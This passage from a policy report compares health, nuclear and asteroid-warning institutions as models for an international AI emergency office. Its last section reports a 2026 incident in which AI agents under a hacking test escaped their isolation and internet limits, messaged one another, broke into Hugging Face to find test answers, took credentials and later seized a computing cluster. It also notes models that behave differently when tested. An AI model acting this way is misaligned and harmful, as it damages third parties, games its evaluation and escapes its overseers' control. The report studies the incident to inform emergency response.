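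Blame for a missed emergency would instead lower the threshold. If the memory of a disaster led the Director-General to treat L as 100 while C stayed at 1, the threshold for declaring an emergency would be 1 percent. In both cases the scientists could still estimate p honestly. Their advice suffers only if they start adjusting p to suit the decision they expect.

The illustration doesn't fit Ebola very well. As CMAJ noted, the scale of the epidemic was clear by May or June 2014. If the probability of disaster was then 50 percent, officials would have had to rate the harm of a declaration at 25 for waiting to seem sensible. Fear of repeating the H1N1 row may have caused some of the delay, but it is hard to believe it accounts for two months. Warnings that never reached the top and reluctance to offend governments seem more important.

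Written estimates would be better evidence. If the WHO's scientists recorded a probability before each decision, outsiders could see whether a 5 percent risk led to a declaration before a public controversy but not after one. They could also compare the estimates with what later happened to check whether the scientists had begun to bias them. Minutes or emails from the time would also help if they showed officials citing earlier criticism as a reason to wait. The panel's finding is weaker evidence because the panel reported it a year later and did not estimate how much each cause contributed.

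The WHO usually rates risk in words such as "high" or "low", which makes these comparisons difficult. There are also few cases to compare, since Hemmat et al. counted only seven declarations. An AI emergency office could avoid the first problem by rating risk in numbers from the start. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) expects false alarms about AI to damage credibility and create pressure to relax standards. The office should therefore probably also record what people said about its last alarm.

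### COVID-19

The Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 to discuss a new coronavirus in the Chinese city of Wuhan. China had confirmed more than 500 cases. The members split almost evenly over whether this was an international emergency, and several thought it was too early to declare one, partly because the regulations offered only a full emergency or none. Tedros didn't declare one. The committee met again a week later and advised him to declare one, which he did on 30 January.

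Much of the committee's difficulty came from depending on China for information. Chinese officials did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people, and the WHO had no right to send investigators without permission. In June 2020 the Associated Press reported on recordings of internal meetings in which WHO officials complained about China's delays while the organisation praised China in public. They apparently hoped that praise would keep information coming.

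This is better evidence against combining the tasks than anything from 2009 or 2014. An emergency coordinator has good reason to flatter a government because it needs that government's cooperation, but the world also needed a frank account of how little China was sharing. A separate scientific body could have given one, though China would have shared even less with it if the account caused offense. An AI coordinator might face the same conflict with a developer that controlled the only logs of an incident.

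The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which the WHO set up at governments' request, reported in May 2021. Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former heads of government of New Zealand and Liberia, led it. The panel concluded that the WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January 2020, about a week earlier than it did. It was more critical of the many countries that then waited through February to see what would happen. A separate body would have had the same trouble getting those countries to act.

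The panel wanted the WHO to be free to publish information about dangerous outbreaks without a government's approval, and to send experts to investigate at short notice. It also recommended limiting the Director-General to a single seven-year term. A combined AI body might set a similar limit for its chief scientist, but the panel's limit would apply to the person who makes the emergency decisions.

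In its study of past crises, Chatham House similarly found that the WHO had no means of enforcement and had already been losing strength before the pandemic, while governments disputed the experts' authority and put their national interests first.

The argument over airborne spread was more purely scientific. On 28 March 2020, the WHO told the public on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne. It thought people mostly caught the virus from surfaces and from larger droplets, which fall to the ground within a metre or two. In July, 239 scientists signed an appeal asking health authorities to recognise that tiny particles could stay in the air and infect people across a room. The WHO then accepted that this might happen in crowded, badly ventilated places, but it didn't clearly describe airborne spread as a main route until 2021.

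The delay mattered because distance and handwashing protect people from droplets, but protection from airborne particles requires ventilation and better masks. Running the emergency may have made it harder for the WHO to change its mind. High-quality masks were scarce, so telling hospitals that the virus was airborne would have meant asking many of them to use masks they couldn't buy. The WHO had also stated its first view as a fact, so a correction would have been embarrassing.

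Nobody has shown that either consideration was decisive. For decades, infection-control specialists had reserved the word "airborne" for a few diseases, such as measles and tuberculosis, and many wanted stronger proof before adding another. National health agencies made similar mistakes. A separate scientific panel would probably have recruited many of the same specialists, although telling hospitals something they couldn't act on might have been easier for it.

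### What governments repaired

After the 2014 Ebola epidemic, some people proposed creating a new agency for health emergencies or giving the work to another part of the UN. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel rejected both ideas. It estimated that a new agency would take one to two years to create and cost at least $100 million to set up and another $100 million a year to run, before it did any work in the field. The agency would still have to rely on the WHO's scientists, which the panel thought would create "an unnecessary interface".

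The UN had tried something similar during the epidemic, when it set up a special Ebola mission in September 2014. The mission attracted money and political attention but was less successful at coordinating work in the affected countries. Stocking said it was difficult to build a new system in the middle of a crisis, according to CIDRAP's *WHO independent panel calls out Ebola response flaws*. The panel's reasoning applies less well to AI, because there is no equivalent of the WHO that a new emergency office would duplicate.

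In 2016 the WHO combined its outbreak and humanitarian work in a Health Emergencies Programme. According to the WHO, an independent committee oversees and guides the programme, advises the Director-General and reports to the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of member governments. These changes gave the emergency staff clearer leadership and closer supervision, but did much less to shield the WHO's scientists from the emergency staff. In 2019 the WHO created a science division under a chief scientist, but the Director-General chooses the chief scientist.

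Governments then amended the regulations, and most of the changes took effect in September 2025. The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024) adds a new top level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or is likely to, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. The panel on Ebola had asked governments to consider a lower level of alarm, to get attention before a full emergency, but governments rejected a proposal for an early alert and added the higher level instead.

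Under the amended rules, if a government refuses the WHO's help and the danger is great enough, the WHO "should" share what it knows with other countries. Previously, it only had the option. A committee of governments will monitor how countries apply the rules, but it can't punish anyone. Eleven states rejected the amendments. Most said they needed parliamentary approval first, while others had political objections, including the United States, which has also left the WHO.

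The World Health Assembly also asked the Director-General to develop a "risk assessment approach" for deciding on emergencies and to review it regularly with governments. If that approach produced a written threshold, outsiders could more easily tell when WHO had shifted it in response to blame.

### An early alarm in 2026

The amended regulations soon faced a serious test when Tedros declared an emergency on 17 May 2026 over an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a type of Ebola, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) records eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in the Congo, and two confirmed cases in Uganda. Eight of the first 13 samples tested positive, which suggested that the outbreak was much larger than these counts.

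He declared the emergency before convening the Emergency Committee, which no Director-General had done before, according to remarks WHO (2026) published three days later. He had consulted both countries' health ministers first. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him. In 2014, Chan had waited to declare an emergency until there were several times as many cases.

So a combined body can raise an alarm quickly, even after years of criticism. Blame for missing Ebola in 2014 may have lowered its threshold for doing so, but this time both governments were also open about the outbreak, and the virus had already reached Uganda's capital. Given that evidence, a Director-General with a fairly high threshold might have made the same decision.

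The early alarm did not stop the epidemic. By 17 November, the Congo had reported more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths across eight provinces, according to WHO (2026). The virus had circulated for some time before anyone detected it. Health workers had no approved vaccine or treatment for this type of Ebola, and fighting had driven more than 100,000 people from their homes in the province where the virus was first found. Separating scientists from emergency staff more fully would not have solved any of these problems.

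Uganda did much better, with only 20 confirmed cases. In August its government declared the outbreak over without waiting the usual 42 days after the last case. The WHO's regional director for Africa defended the decision, saying people should judge Uganda by its success in containing the virus, according to allAfrica's *WHO Defends Uganda's Early End to Ebola Outbreak* (2026). That success doesn't answer the scientific question of whether a hidden case might remain. The WHO also had reason to stay on good terms with Uganda, which had since sent health workers to help in the Congo. But no new cases had appeared by 28 August, when the Emergency Committee reported, according to the WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

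A more worrying example is the WHO's May statement, which told other countries not to close their borders or restrict travel and trade because such measures "have no basis in science". The practical advice was reasonable, since countries that expect punishment are slower to report outbreaks and travellers may switch to unmonitored crossings. But "no basis in science" goes too far as a general claim. In March 2020, Matteo Chinazzi and colleagues estimated in the journal *Science* that the travel quarantine of Wuhan had cut the number of COVID-19 cases reaching other countries by nearly 80 percent until mid-February.

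Ebola spreads differently from COVID-19, and the same WHO statement recommended that infected people and their contacts not travel abroad. A coordinator that wants borders to stay open may still be tempted to oversimplify the evidence. An independent scientific body could have written that travel bans sometimes slow an outbreak, and left the emergency staff to explain why bans were a bad idea in this case.

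### How the EU divides the work

The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) has assessed health risks for the EU since 2005. Like the EU's food safety authority, it leaves it to the European Commission and national governments to decide how to respond. A committee of national health officials coordinates those decisions.

In September 2021 the EU created the Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA), a department of the Commission that buys and stockpiles vaccines, medicines and equipment. HERA does only part of an emergency coordinator's job. Under a 2022 law, the Commission itself can declare an EU-wide health emergency after considering advice from a separate committee of experts.

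The division between ECDC and HERA was most useful during the 2022 mpox outbreak. ECDC published a risk assessment in May, and in June HERA bought about 109,000 doses of vaccine for countries that needed them. ECDC's scientists would not have had to defend the purchase if the outbreak had faded, and HERA could tell that a vaccine would be useful without having its own disease experts. Mpox spread slowly enough for this arrangement to work, but it has not yet been tested in a fast pandemic.

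When COVID-19 arrived, HERA did not yet exist, but ECDC was already separate from the officials who ran the response. On 14 February 2020, two weeks after the WHO had declared an emergency, ECDC still rated the risk to people in the EU as low. A week later, Italy discovered a large outbreak in Lombardy. ECDC underestimated the danger even though it had no emergency declaration to defend and no duty to negotiate with China.

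The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, later found that ECDC had relied on incomplete data from national authorities and had no power to demand more. The WHO had a very similar problem with China. An AI panel that could read only what developers chose to publish would have the same problem, even if governments kept it out of emergency work.

ECDC did slightly better than the WHO on airborne spread. In its June 2020 guidance on ventilation, ECDC still treated large droplets as the main route of infection, but it acknowledged growing evidence that smaller particles had contributed to some outbreaks. The WHO made a similar concession a few weeks later. The EU has since given ECDC some of the practical duties that the original division between advisers and responders had withheld. Under a 2022 law, ECDC can recommend how countries should respond to a threat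 and send experts to help with outbreaks.

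## Can responders rely on another body's science? The record in nuclear accidents and asteroid warnings

If governments keep AI scientists out of the emergency office, its staff will have to rely on another institution's findings. Nuclear officials already do this. The IAEA coordinates the international response to radiation emergencies, while a separate UN committee studies what radiation does to people. Astronomers divide the work similarly, with one network calculating whether an asteroid might hit the Earth and a group of space agencies planning the response. The Fukushima accident tested the first arrangement in 2011, and an asteroid tested the second in early 2025.

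### What the IAEA can do in an emergency

On 28 April 1986, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant found radioactive particles from Chernobyl, where a reactor had exploded two days earlier. The Soviet government hadn't told anyone abroad. By 26 September, governments had adopted two conventions, one on notifying other countries of a nuclear accident and one on helping the country where it happened. The notification convention took effect on 27 October and now has 136 parties, according to the OECD NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

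Governments could move that fast partly because the convention required little of them. It needed the consent of only three states to take effect, and it mainly obliges states to pass on information. Under the text in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), a state must "forthwith" report an accident that could send a significant amount of radiation into another country. It must then supply whatever it knows about the cause, the release, the weather and the likely course of events. The IAEA forwards the report, and both the IAEA and the states must keep a contact point open at all hours.

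The convention does not require the IAEA to check the report or add its own analysis. States must report only accidents that might matter to another country. They "may" report others, so a government that expects to contain its accident can stay silent.

Under the assistance convention, a country can ask for experts or equipment, and other countries decide whether to send them. The IAEA likewise includes assistance among its emergency roles, but only "on request".

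The IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre runs around the clock with 29 permanent experts and more than 200 staff on standby, according to the agency's *From Preparedness to Resilience*. The permanent experts alone are about three times the ten people that an AI desk with two specialists on duty would need. The standby staff normally do other work at the agency, the kind of sharing that supporters of a combined body have in mind.

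### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power that cooled the reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Three of them melted down over the next few days. The IAEA says it put its emergency centre into full response mode immediately, and it was in touch with Japanese regulators within hours. But it held no press conference until 14 March, two days after the first explosion, and its experts didn't start work on the ground for a week, according to Brumfiel's April 2011 *Nature* article, *Nuclear Agency Faces Reform Calls*.

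The IAEA's briefings, when they came, mostly listed temperatures, pressures and radiation readings with little explanation. On health, the agency repeated the Japanese government's statements. Olli Heinonen, a nuclear expert at Harvard, told Brumfiel that the agency should have given its own assessment and sought any information it lacked. Andreas Persbo, an arms control specialist, replied in effect that a reactor operator won't stop to file reports with the IAEA during a meltdown.

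The IAEA had some of the skills to assess the Fukushima accident independently but wasn't allowed to use them fully. Elena Buglova, who headed its emergency centre, later said that its mandate in 2011 didn't include forecasting how the accident might develop or assessing its possible consequences for member states (PreventionWeb's *Review of the IAEA emergency assessment and prognosis tools*). The agency also lacked data, because the plant had lost power to many of its instruments and the operator didn't publicly confirm until May that the fuel had melted.

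The IAEA's mandate probably doesn't explain everything. *Unleashing the Nuclear Watchdog* (Findlay 2012), a study of the whole agency, called it "effective and efficient — mostly", but found that it hadn't used all the authority it already had. The IAEA reported that it had provided "accurate and timely information". That may be true of individual readings, but people wanted to know whether they were safe.

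The WHO did better on that question. When radioactive iodine rose to worrying levels in Tokyo's tap water, the WHO said plainly that adults faced no immediate health risk. This supports the case for combined bodies, since the WHO has its own scientists, but its task was easier. It could compare a measurement of the water with what doctors already knew, while the IAEA would have had to work out what was happening inside wrecked reactors.

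Other governments made their own estimates, which conflicted. Japan evacuated people within 20 kilometres of the plant. On 16 March, the United States told its citizens to leave the area within about 80 kilometres, partly because American regulators wrongly believed that a pool of spent fuel had run dry. The IAEA, reporting in 2015 on a meeting of more than 200 experts, noted that countries had no clear way to share the key facts behind such assessments. In an AI emergency, national AI institutes could easily publish conflicting verdicts on the same model, each based on different and incomplete evidence.

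Even the official measure of severity caused confusion. The IAEA's scale for nuclear accidents runs up to 7, but the country where the accident happens chooses the rating. Japan first rated Fukushima 5, treating each reactor as a separate event, then combined them a month later and raised the rating to 7. Mengesha cites the IAEA's shared vocabulary for incidents as something AI lacks. Fukushima shows that such a vocabulary also needs to be applied by someone other than the party that had the accident.

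### Giving the responders their own analysts

After the worst nuclear accident in 25 years, governments gave the IAEA's emergency staff more scientific work. Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's Director General, called for a ministerial conference less than three weeks after the tsunami, according to the American Nuclear Society. Member states unanimously endorsed the resulting action plan in September 2011. Under the plan, the IAEA was to give governments and the public an analysis of the available information and a "prognosis of possible scenarios" in any emergency at a nuclear power plant. Governments later extended this role to all radiation emergencies.

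The IAEA described the new procedure in 2015. Its response team collects plant data and radiation measurements and asks the country concerned for anything missing. It can send the data to countries that have volunteered to run calculations. The team then judges whether measures such as evacuation broadly follow the agency's safety standards and estimates the range of ways the accident could develop.

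Before publishing its conclusions, the agency shows them to the country that had the accident and seeks its agreement. If they can't agree within a reasonable time, the Director General decides what to do next. This is better than repeating official statements, but the government with the most to hide still sees the conclusions first, and the procedure doesn't guarantee that disputed conclusions will ever be published.

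In December 2013, thieves in Mexico stole a truck carrying a dangerous radioactive source. The IAEA publicly agreed with the Mexican authorities that people were safe, and a Mexican expert told the 2015 meeting that the statement had improved press coverage. An accident in which the IAEA's analysts thought the government was wrong would be a more useful test, because agreeing with a government is easy.

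The new task also took a long time to organise. Experts from 53 countries were still reviewing the computer tools in late 2016, and the IAEA (2020) published its operations manual more than eight years after the action plan. Reactors change slowly enough for such a manual to stay useful, but an AI agency that took eight years would be writing instructions for models no longer in use.

One part of the nuclear preparation would transfer well to AI. The experts at the 2015 meeting distinguished static data, such as a reactor's design, from dynamic data, such as whether its cooling still works. Operators can hand over static data years before an accident. AI developers could similarly hand over each model's test results and the names of the people able to withdraw it, so that emergency staff would need to ask only about what had changed. The staff would have to keep their requests short, because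 the nuclear experts also found that too much data can obscure the few readings that matter.

### The separate committee on radiation

The UN General Assembly created the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) in 1955, when governments were worried about fallout from bomb tests. Its member states nominate scientists, who review research on how much radiation people receive and how it affects them. The committee doesn't regulate anything or respond to accidents.

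UNSCEAR decided in May 2011 to study Fukushima. It reported its main findings to the General Assembly in October 2013 and published the full assessment in April 2014, three years after the accident. It found no deaths or acute illnesses caused by radiation, and expected no discernible rise in disease among the public, although the most exposed children might have a slightly higher risk of thyroid cancer. In a March 2021 update, UNSCEAR largely confirmed these findings and attributed the many thyroid cancers that doctors had since found in Fukushima's children to unusually sensitive screening.

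On 12 March 2011, officials deciding whom to evacuate needed to know whether the reactors were losing their cooling and which way the wind was blowing. They did not need a new study of radiation and health, so their decision did not depend on the report that came three years later. The experts at the 2015 meeting likewise thought that urgent decisions should be based on conditions at the plant, because measurements and detailed dose estimates come too late.

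Officials were also already using UNSCEAR's earlier work. For decades its reviews had informed the recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection, and the IAEA had built its safety standards on those recommendations. The standards include readings at which officials should act without waiting for further assessment. A separate scientific body can therefore serve responders well if someone has turned its findings into instructions beforehand. For AI, that might mean agreeing in advance which test results make a model dangerous enough to withdraw at the first sign of escape.

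UNSCEAR's slowness mattered more in the following two years, when families were deciding whether to go home. The WHO, which has emergency duties, published preliminary estimates of radiation doses in May 2012 and an assessment of health risks in February 2013, more than a year before UNSCEAR's full report. The WHO used early data and deliberately cautious assumptions, and UNSCEAR later arrived at lower doses, but the WHO's rougher answer was good enough to be useful.

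Separation doesn't explain the whole delay, because careful assessments of a large accident take years wherever the scientists work. The IAEA's own full report took some 180 experts from 42 countries more than two years, according to the agency, and came out in 2015, after UNSCEAR's. NS Energy (2015) wrote that much of it was already familiar, but that having a single authoritative account was valuable.

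Keeping UNSCEAR separate from the IAEA should make people more likely to trust its findings, but doctors' groups opposed to nuclear power still attacked its report in June 2014, saying it underestimated the harm. The IAEA's founding statute requires it to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to the world, so anyone suspicious of nuclear power has a reason to doubt its verdict on a nuclear accident. UNSCEAR has no such mission, and it had no evacuation advice of its own to defend.

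Greenpeace (2015) made a similar complaint about the IAEA's report, which also expected no discernible health effects. Greenpeace argued that radiation would harm thousands of people. Both claims can be true. UNSCEAR estimated that people in Japan would receive a combined lifetime dose of about 48,000 person-sieverts. A common assumption is that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, however small the dose, with roughly a 5 percent chance of cancer per sievert. Multiplying 48,000 by 0.05 gives 2,400 cancers.

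Around a third of Japan's roughly 128 million people would develop cancer anyway, which is more than 40 million cases. Chance alone could change that total by several thousand, so no study could detect an extra 2,400. UNSCEAR advises against this multiplication for very small doses because nobody knows whether the rule still holds at such doses. Greenpeace saw the rule as the accepted basis for protecting people. The dispute was about how to describe a harm too small to measure, and moving the scientists to another building would not have settled it.

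Keeping UNSCEAR separate probably helped the IAEA, which could cite another institution's dose estimates instead of asking people to trust only its own. The benefit was modest, and the separation did little to hinder the IAEA's responders because they had usable standards when an emergency happened.

### When findings cost access

The IAEA also inspects nuclear sites to check that countries aren't secretly diverting material to weapons. On 31 May 2025, it told its member governments that Iran had once used undeclared nuclear material at several sites, and that Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium had grown to more than 400 kilograms. On 12 June, the agency's board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran was breaking its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites there on 22 June.

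Iran's leaders accused the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, of helping to justify the attack, although he had said during the war that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. On 2 July, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and the remaining inspectors left two days later. Some returned in late August, but only to a power station that Israel and the United States hadn't bombed.

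It is hard to say how much of this was a reaction to the findings, since the bombing was a much larger grievance. An episode from June 2022, when nobody was bombing Iran's nuclear sites, is clearer evidence. The board criticised Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium, and Iran removed 27 of the agency's surveillance cameras.

During the 2025 war, the IAEA's emergency centre also had to find out whether the damaged sites were leaking. It reported no rise in radiation outside them, relying largely on information from the Iranian authorities. Its staff were asking for help from a government that blamed the IAEA for the war. A separate emergency office might have found it easier to ask, though Iran had its own reasons to tell its neighbours that no radiation was reaching them.

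This risk comes mainly from inspection. The UN's AI panel works from published research, so a government or company that disliked a report would have no access to withdraw. That would change if governments let assessors into laboratories. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that China already can't accept rules that give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the files that make up a trained model. If one AI agency inspected, assessed and coordinated emergency responses, a government or company that disliked its findings could stop answering its calls during a crisis.

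The nuclear record is also too favourable a guide to AI because nuclear accidents are easier to locate and detect. Reactors stand at known addresses, and other countries can measure radiation from outside. The Swedish workers discovered the Chernobyl accident without Soviet permission, and Iran's neighbours could have detected a large leak in 2025. An AI agent copying itself between rented servers gives off nothing that a neighbouring country can measure. Responders would therefore depend even more on the consent of states, which is already the main weakness of the nuclear system, and they would depend on the consent of companies too.

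### Two linked bodies for asteroids

In 2013 the UN General Assembly welcomed a plan for two bodies to deal with asteroids, and both started work in 2014. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) links observatories and space institutions that find asteroids and calculate their paths. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together space agencies to work out how a spacecraft might study or deflect an asteroid. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs passes warnings to governments and acts as SMPAG's secretariat.

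The two bodies agreed in advance on when each should act, and IAWN and SMPAG's *Status report* (2017) explains the reasoning.

| Action | Chance of impact | Size | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN warns governments | Over 1% | Over 10 metres | No limit |
| Countries start planning on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years |
| SMPAG starts planning missions | Over 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years |

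The astronomers described the 1 percent threshold for a warning as a compromise between alarming people too much and telling them too late. The formula used earlier for declaring a health emergency implies that this threshold suits an action that would prevent a loss at least 100 times its cost, while the 10 percent threshold suits one that would prevent a loss ten times its cost. The astronomers chose round numbers by judgement, but they set the lower threshold for the cheaper step. They also gave a more self-interested reason, that an occasional warning would demonstrate "that the IAWN is functioning", which shows that even an assessor with no emergency staff can want to prove it is needed.

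The people in the two bodies overlap a great deal. NASA coordinates IAWN and belongs to SMPAG. The European Space Agency (ESA) chairs SMPAG and runs one of the three centres that calculate orbits for IAWN. One ESA official, Richard Moissl, sat on IAWN's steering committee and led his agency's delegation to SMPAG. IAWN also has a permanent seat in SMPAG. This overlap makes communication easy, but it means the experts are not separate from the agencies that would fly the missions, even though the two jobs are. The arrangement is therefore better evidence about linked bodies than about independent ones.

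### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. Two days later, astronomers raised it from 0 to 1 on the Torino scale, which runs to 10 and shows how much concern an asteroid deserves. As they observed it further, the estimated chance of an impact with Earth on 22 December 2032 kept rising.

When the estimate passed about 0.5 percent, the three orbit centres began comparing results to find out why they differed. The estimate crossed 1 percent on 27 January 2025 (IAWN 2025). SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) reports that the steering committee prepared a notice once the centres agreed that the estimate had crossed 1 percent. The notice went out on 29 January and gave a probability of 1.3 percent. Kofler, who works with both bodies at the UN, writes in *Near Earth Asteroids* that this was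 the first formal asteroid warning the UN had sent to all its members.

In the notice, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), IAWN estimated that the asteroid was 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to cause blast damage up to 50 kilometres away. IAWN added that by April the chance of impact might rise to "a couple tens of percent" but would more likely fall below 1 percent.

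The estimated chance of an impact can rise before it drops almost to zero. Suppose an asteroid could cross the Earth's path anywhere along a line 1 million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. The Earth is about 13,000 kilometres wide, so it covers 1.3 percent of the line. Better observations then shorten the line to 420,000 kilometres. If the Earth is still on it, the chance is now 3.1 percent, although the asteroid's path hasn't changed. A few more nights of observations shorten the line until the Earth is no longer on it, and the chance drops almost to zero. The real calculations are more complicated, but the estimates for 2024 YR4 followed this pattern.

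| Date in 2025 | Chance of impact | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 1.3% | IAWN warned the UN and SMPAG |
| 31 January | 1.3% | SMPAG met and decided it was too early to act |
| 5 February | 1.6% | SMPAG met again and still thought mission plans premature |
| 18 February | 3.1% | The estimate peaked |
| 21 February | Below 1% | IAWN kept watching to be sure |
| 24 February | 0.004% | IAWN gave the all-clear |

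SMPAG's threshold was hard to apply because it covered asteroids larger than 50 metres, and nobody knew whether this one was. SMPAG considered the case, decided to wait and promised to meet again by early May. In late March the James Webb Space Telescope measured the asteroid at about 60 metres, according to IAWN's *2024 YR4*, but by then the danger had passed. People writing triggers for AI face a similar risk, since responders may not have the number on which a trigger depends.

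On 4 February IAWN also decided that it would issue its next formal notice if the chance of impact rose above 10 percent, fell below 1 percent, or was still above 1 percent when the asteroid faded from view around April. Governments therefore knew how to interpret silence in the meantime. When IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) gave the all-clear, few people treated the original warning as a mistake, because IAWN had said from the start that it would probably withdraw it. The WHO was treated much worse over H1N1, but governments had already spent money on vaccines by then, whereas nobody had evacuated a city or launched a rocket because of 2024 YR4.

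Practice also helped. Since August 2024, SMPAG had been meeting weekly about an invented asteroid, using mock warnings from IAWN. The real warning interrupted this exercise. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) contrasts this with 2004, when a far less organised community faced an almost 3 percent chance that the much larger asteroid Apophis would hit the Earth.

So SMPAG could rely on IAWN's science, and the link between them worked on its first real use. SMPAG itself has had a much easier test, because it only had to decide to wait. Its plan for responding to a credible threat was still a draft in October 2025, according to the *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025). SMPAG can recommend a mission but can't order or pay for one, and nobody knows whether its members would agree on who should fly it.

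### Why AI is harder to watch than an asteroid

Astronomers could publish every estimate and invite the whole world to help, because observing an asteroid and publishing the results don't change its path. But a person using an AI system for an attack would read a public warning and change tactics. Some AI systems can also detect when they are being tested and behave differently, so more observation doesn't always make an estimate more accurate.

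Independent checking was the best feature of the asteroid warning. Three centres ran their own calculations, and their observations came from many telescopes, which protected them against an error at any one observatory. In an AI incident, the developer and its cloud provider might hold the only useful logs. Three institutes could study those logs separately, but their agreement would be weaker evidence if either company had left something out.

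The astronomers could also give a meaningful probability of an impact because they understand gravity extremely well. Nobody has an equally reliable theory of when an AI agent will escape control, so an AI panel's estimate of 1.3 percent would be mostly expert judgement, and three panels might agree simply because they had read the same papers.

IAWN also had time. It sent its notice two days after the estimated chance of impact crossed the threshold, and the delay hardly mattered because the possible impact was nearly eight years away. A two-day delay would be far too long if an AI agent were breaking into hospital computer systems.

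The all-clear might be the hardest part of asteroid warning to copy for AI emergencies. Astronomers can sometimes rule out a collision by checking old photographs for the spot where the asteroid would have been if it were on course to hit the Earth. If the spot is empty, the asteroid will miss, unless it was too faint for the camera to detect. IAWN told its members to use such evidence only as a last resort and with outside review. They didn't need it for 2024 YR4 because they could keep tracking the asteroid. Investigators looking for copies of an escaped AI agent would have to rely almost entirely on searches that found nothing, and they could miss a copy on a server nobody had thought to search.

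## What could an international body do in an AI emergency?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The AI agents taking the test were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions, left messages for one another and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for the test answers.

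Nobody told the agents to do this, and the damage was fairly small. They obtained some internal data and credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models. The breach is still the closest thing to a real test of how the world would handle an AI emergency, because Hugging Face was fighting off agents it couldn't identify while their developer didn't know they had attacked anyone.

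### Who noticed, and when

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after agents overloaded an internal service |
| 8 July | Agents regained internet access and set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents |
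| 16 July | Hugging Face told the public |
| 19 July | An alarm at OpenAI led staff to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |
| 28 July | The OECD's incident monitor listed the breach |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside reviewers published their reports |
| 21 September | The UN's AI panel published its brief |

Most of the dates before September come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had an early chance to stop the agents, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May. They rebuilt the overloaded service, which happened to wipe the agents' message board, and restarted the tests.

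Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. The language models it uses to sort security alerts flagged the break-in, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The agents had moved through its systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face was only partly responsible for ending the attack. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, most of the agents stopped early on 12 July for unknown reasons, and the company locked out the rest the next day. In a separate test, other agents then found keys that the first group had left behind and used them to take over one of OpenAI's computing clusters, which set off the alarm on 19 July.

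Hugging Face had told law enforcement about the breach by the time it told the public. OpenAI announced five days after the public disclosure that its models were responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted. Some other governments' experts were working from the public disclosure. ThaiCERT, Thailand's cyber response team, relayed it on 21 July in a notice titled *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026).

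The first international record seems to have been a database entry, the OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026). An AI system wrote the summary, and a notice above it warned readers not to treat it as the OECD's official view. A second entry, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026), followed on 6 August. Neither company's account mentions any international body helping to detect or stop the agents.

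An international emergency desk might have shortened the attack, though it couldn't have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI hadn't told anyone outside the company what its agents were doing in May and June. From 13 July, Hugging Face had a detailed record of the attack but didn't know who was responsible. A desk with a contact at each leading developer could have asked them all to check whether their tests had reached Hugging Face. If OpenAI had answered within a day, it could have stopped the tests around 14 July, before its agents took over the cluster.

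A national cyber agency could have asked the same question. Both companies are American, so an international desk would have added little except a clear duty to ask. The desk would matter more if a Chinese developer's agents attacked a European hospital, because the hospital's government might not know whom to call.

Hugging Face also needed help that a coordinator could have arranged in advance. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but safeguards blocked their requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. OpenAI (2026) says it later gave Hugging Face access through its programme for trusted security teams. An international body could keep a list of responders whom developers had already vetted, so that a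 hospital in a small country wouldn't have to apply for access during an attack.

### The UN panel's brief

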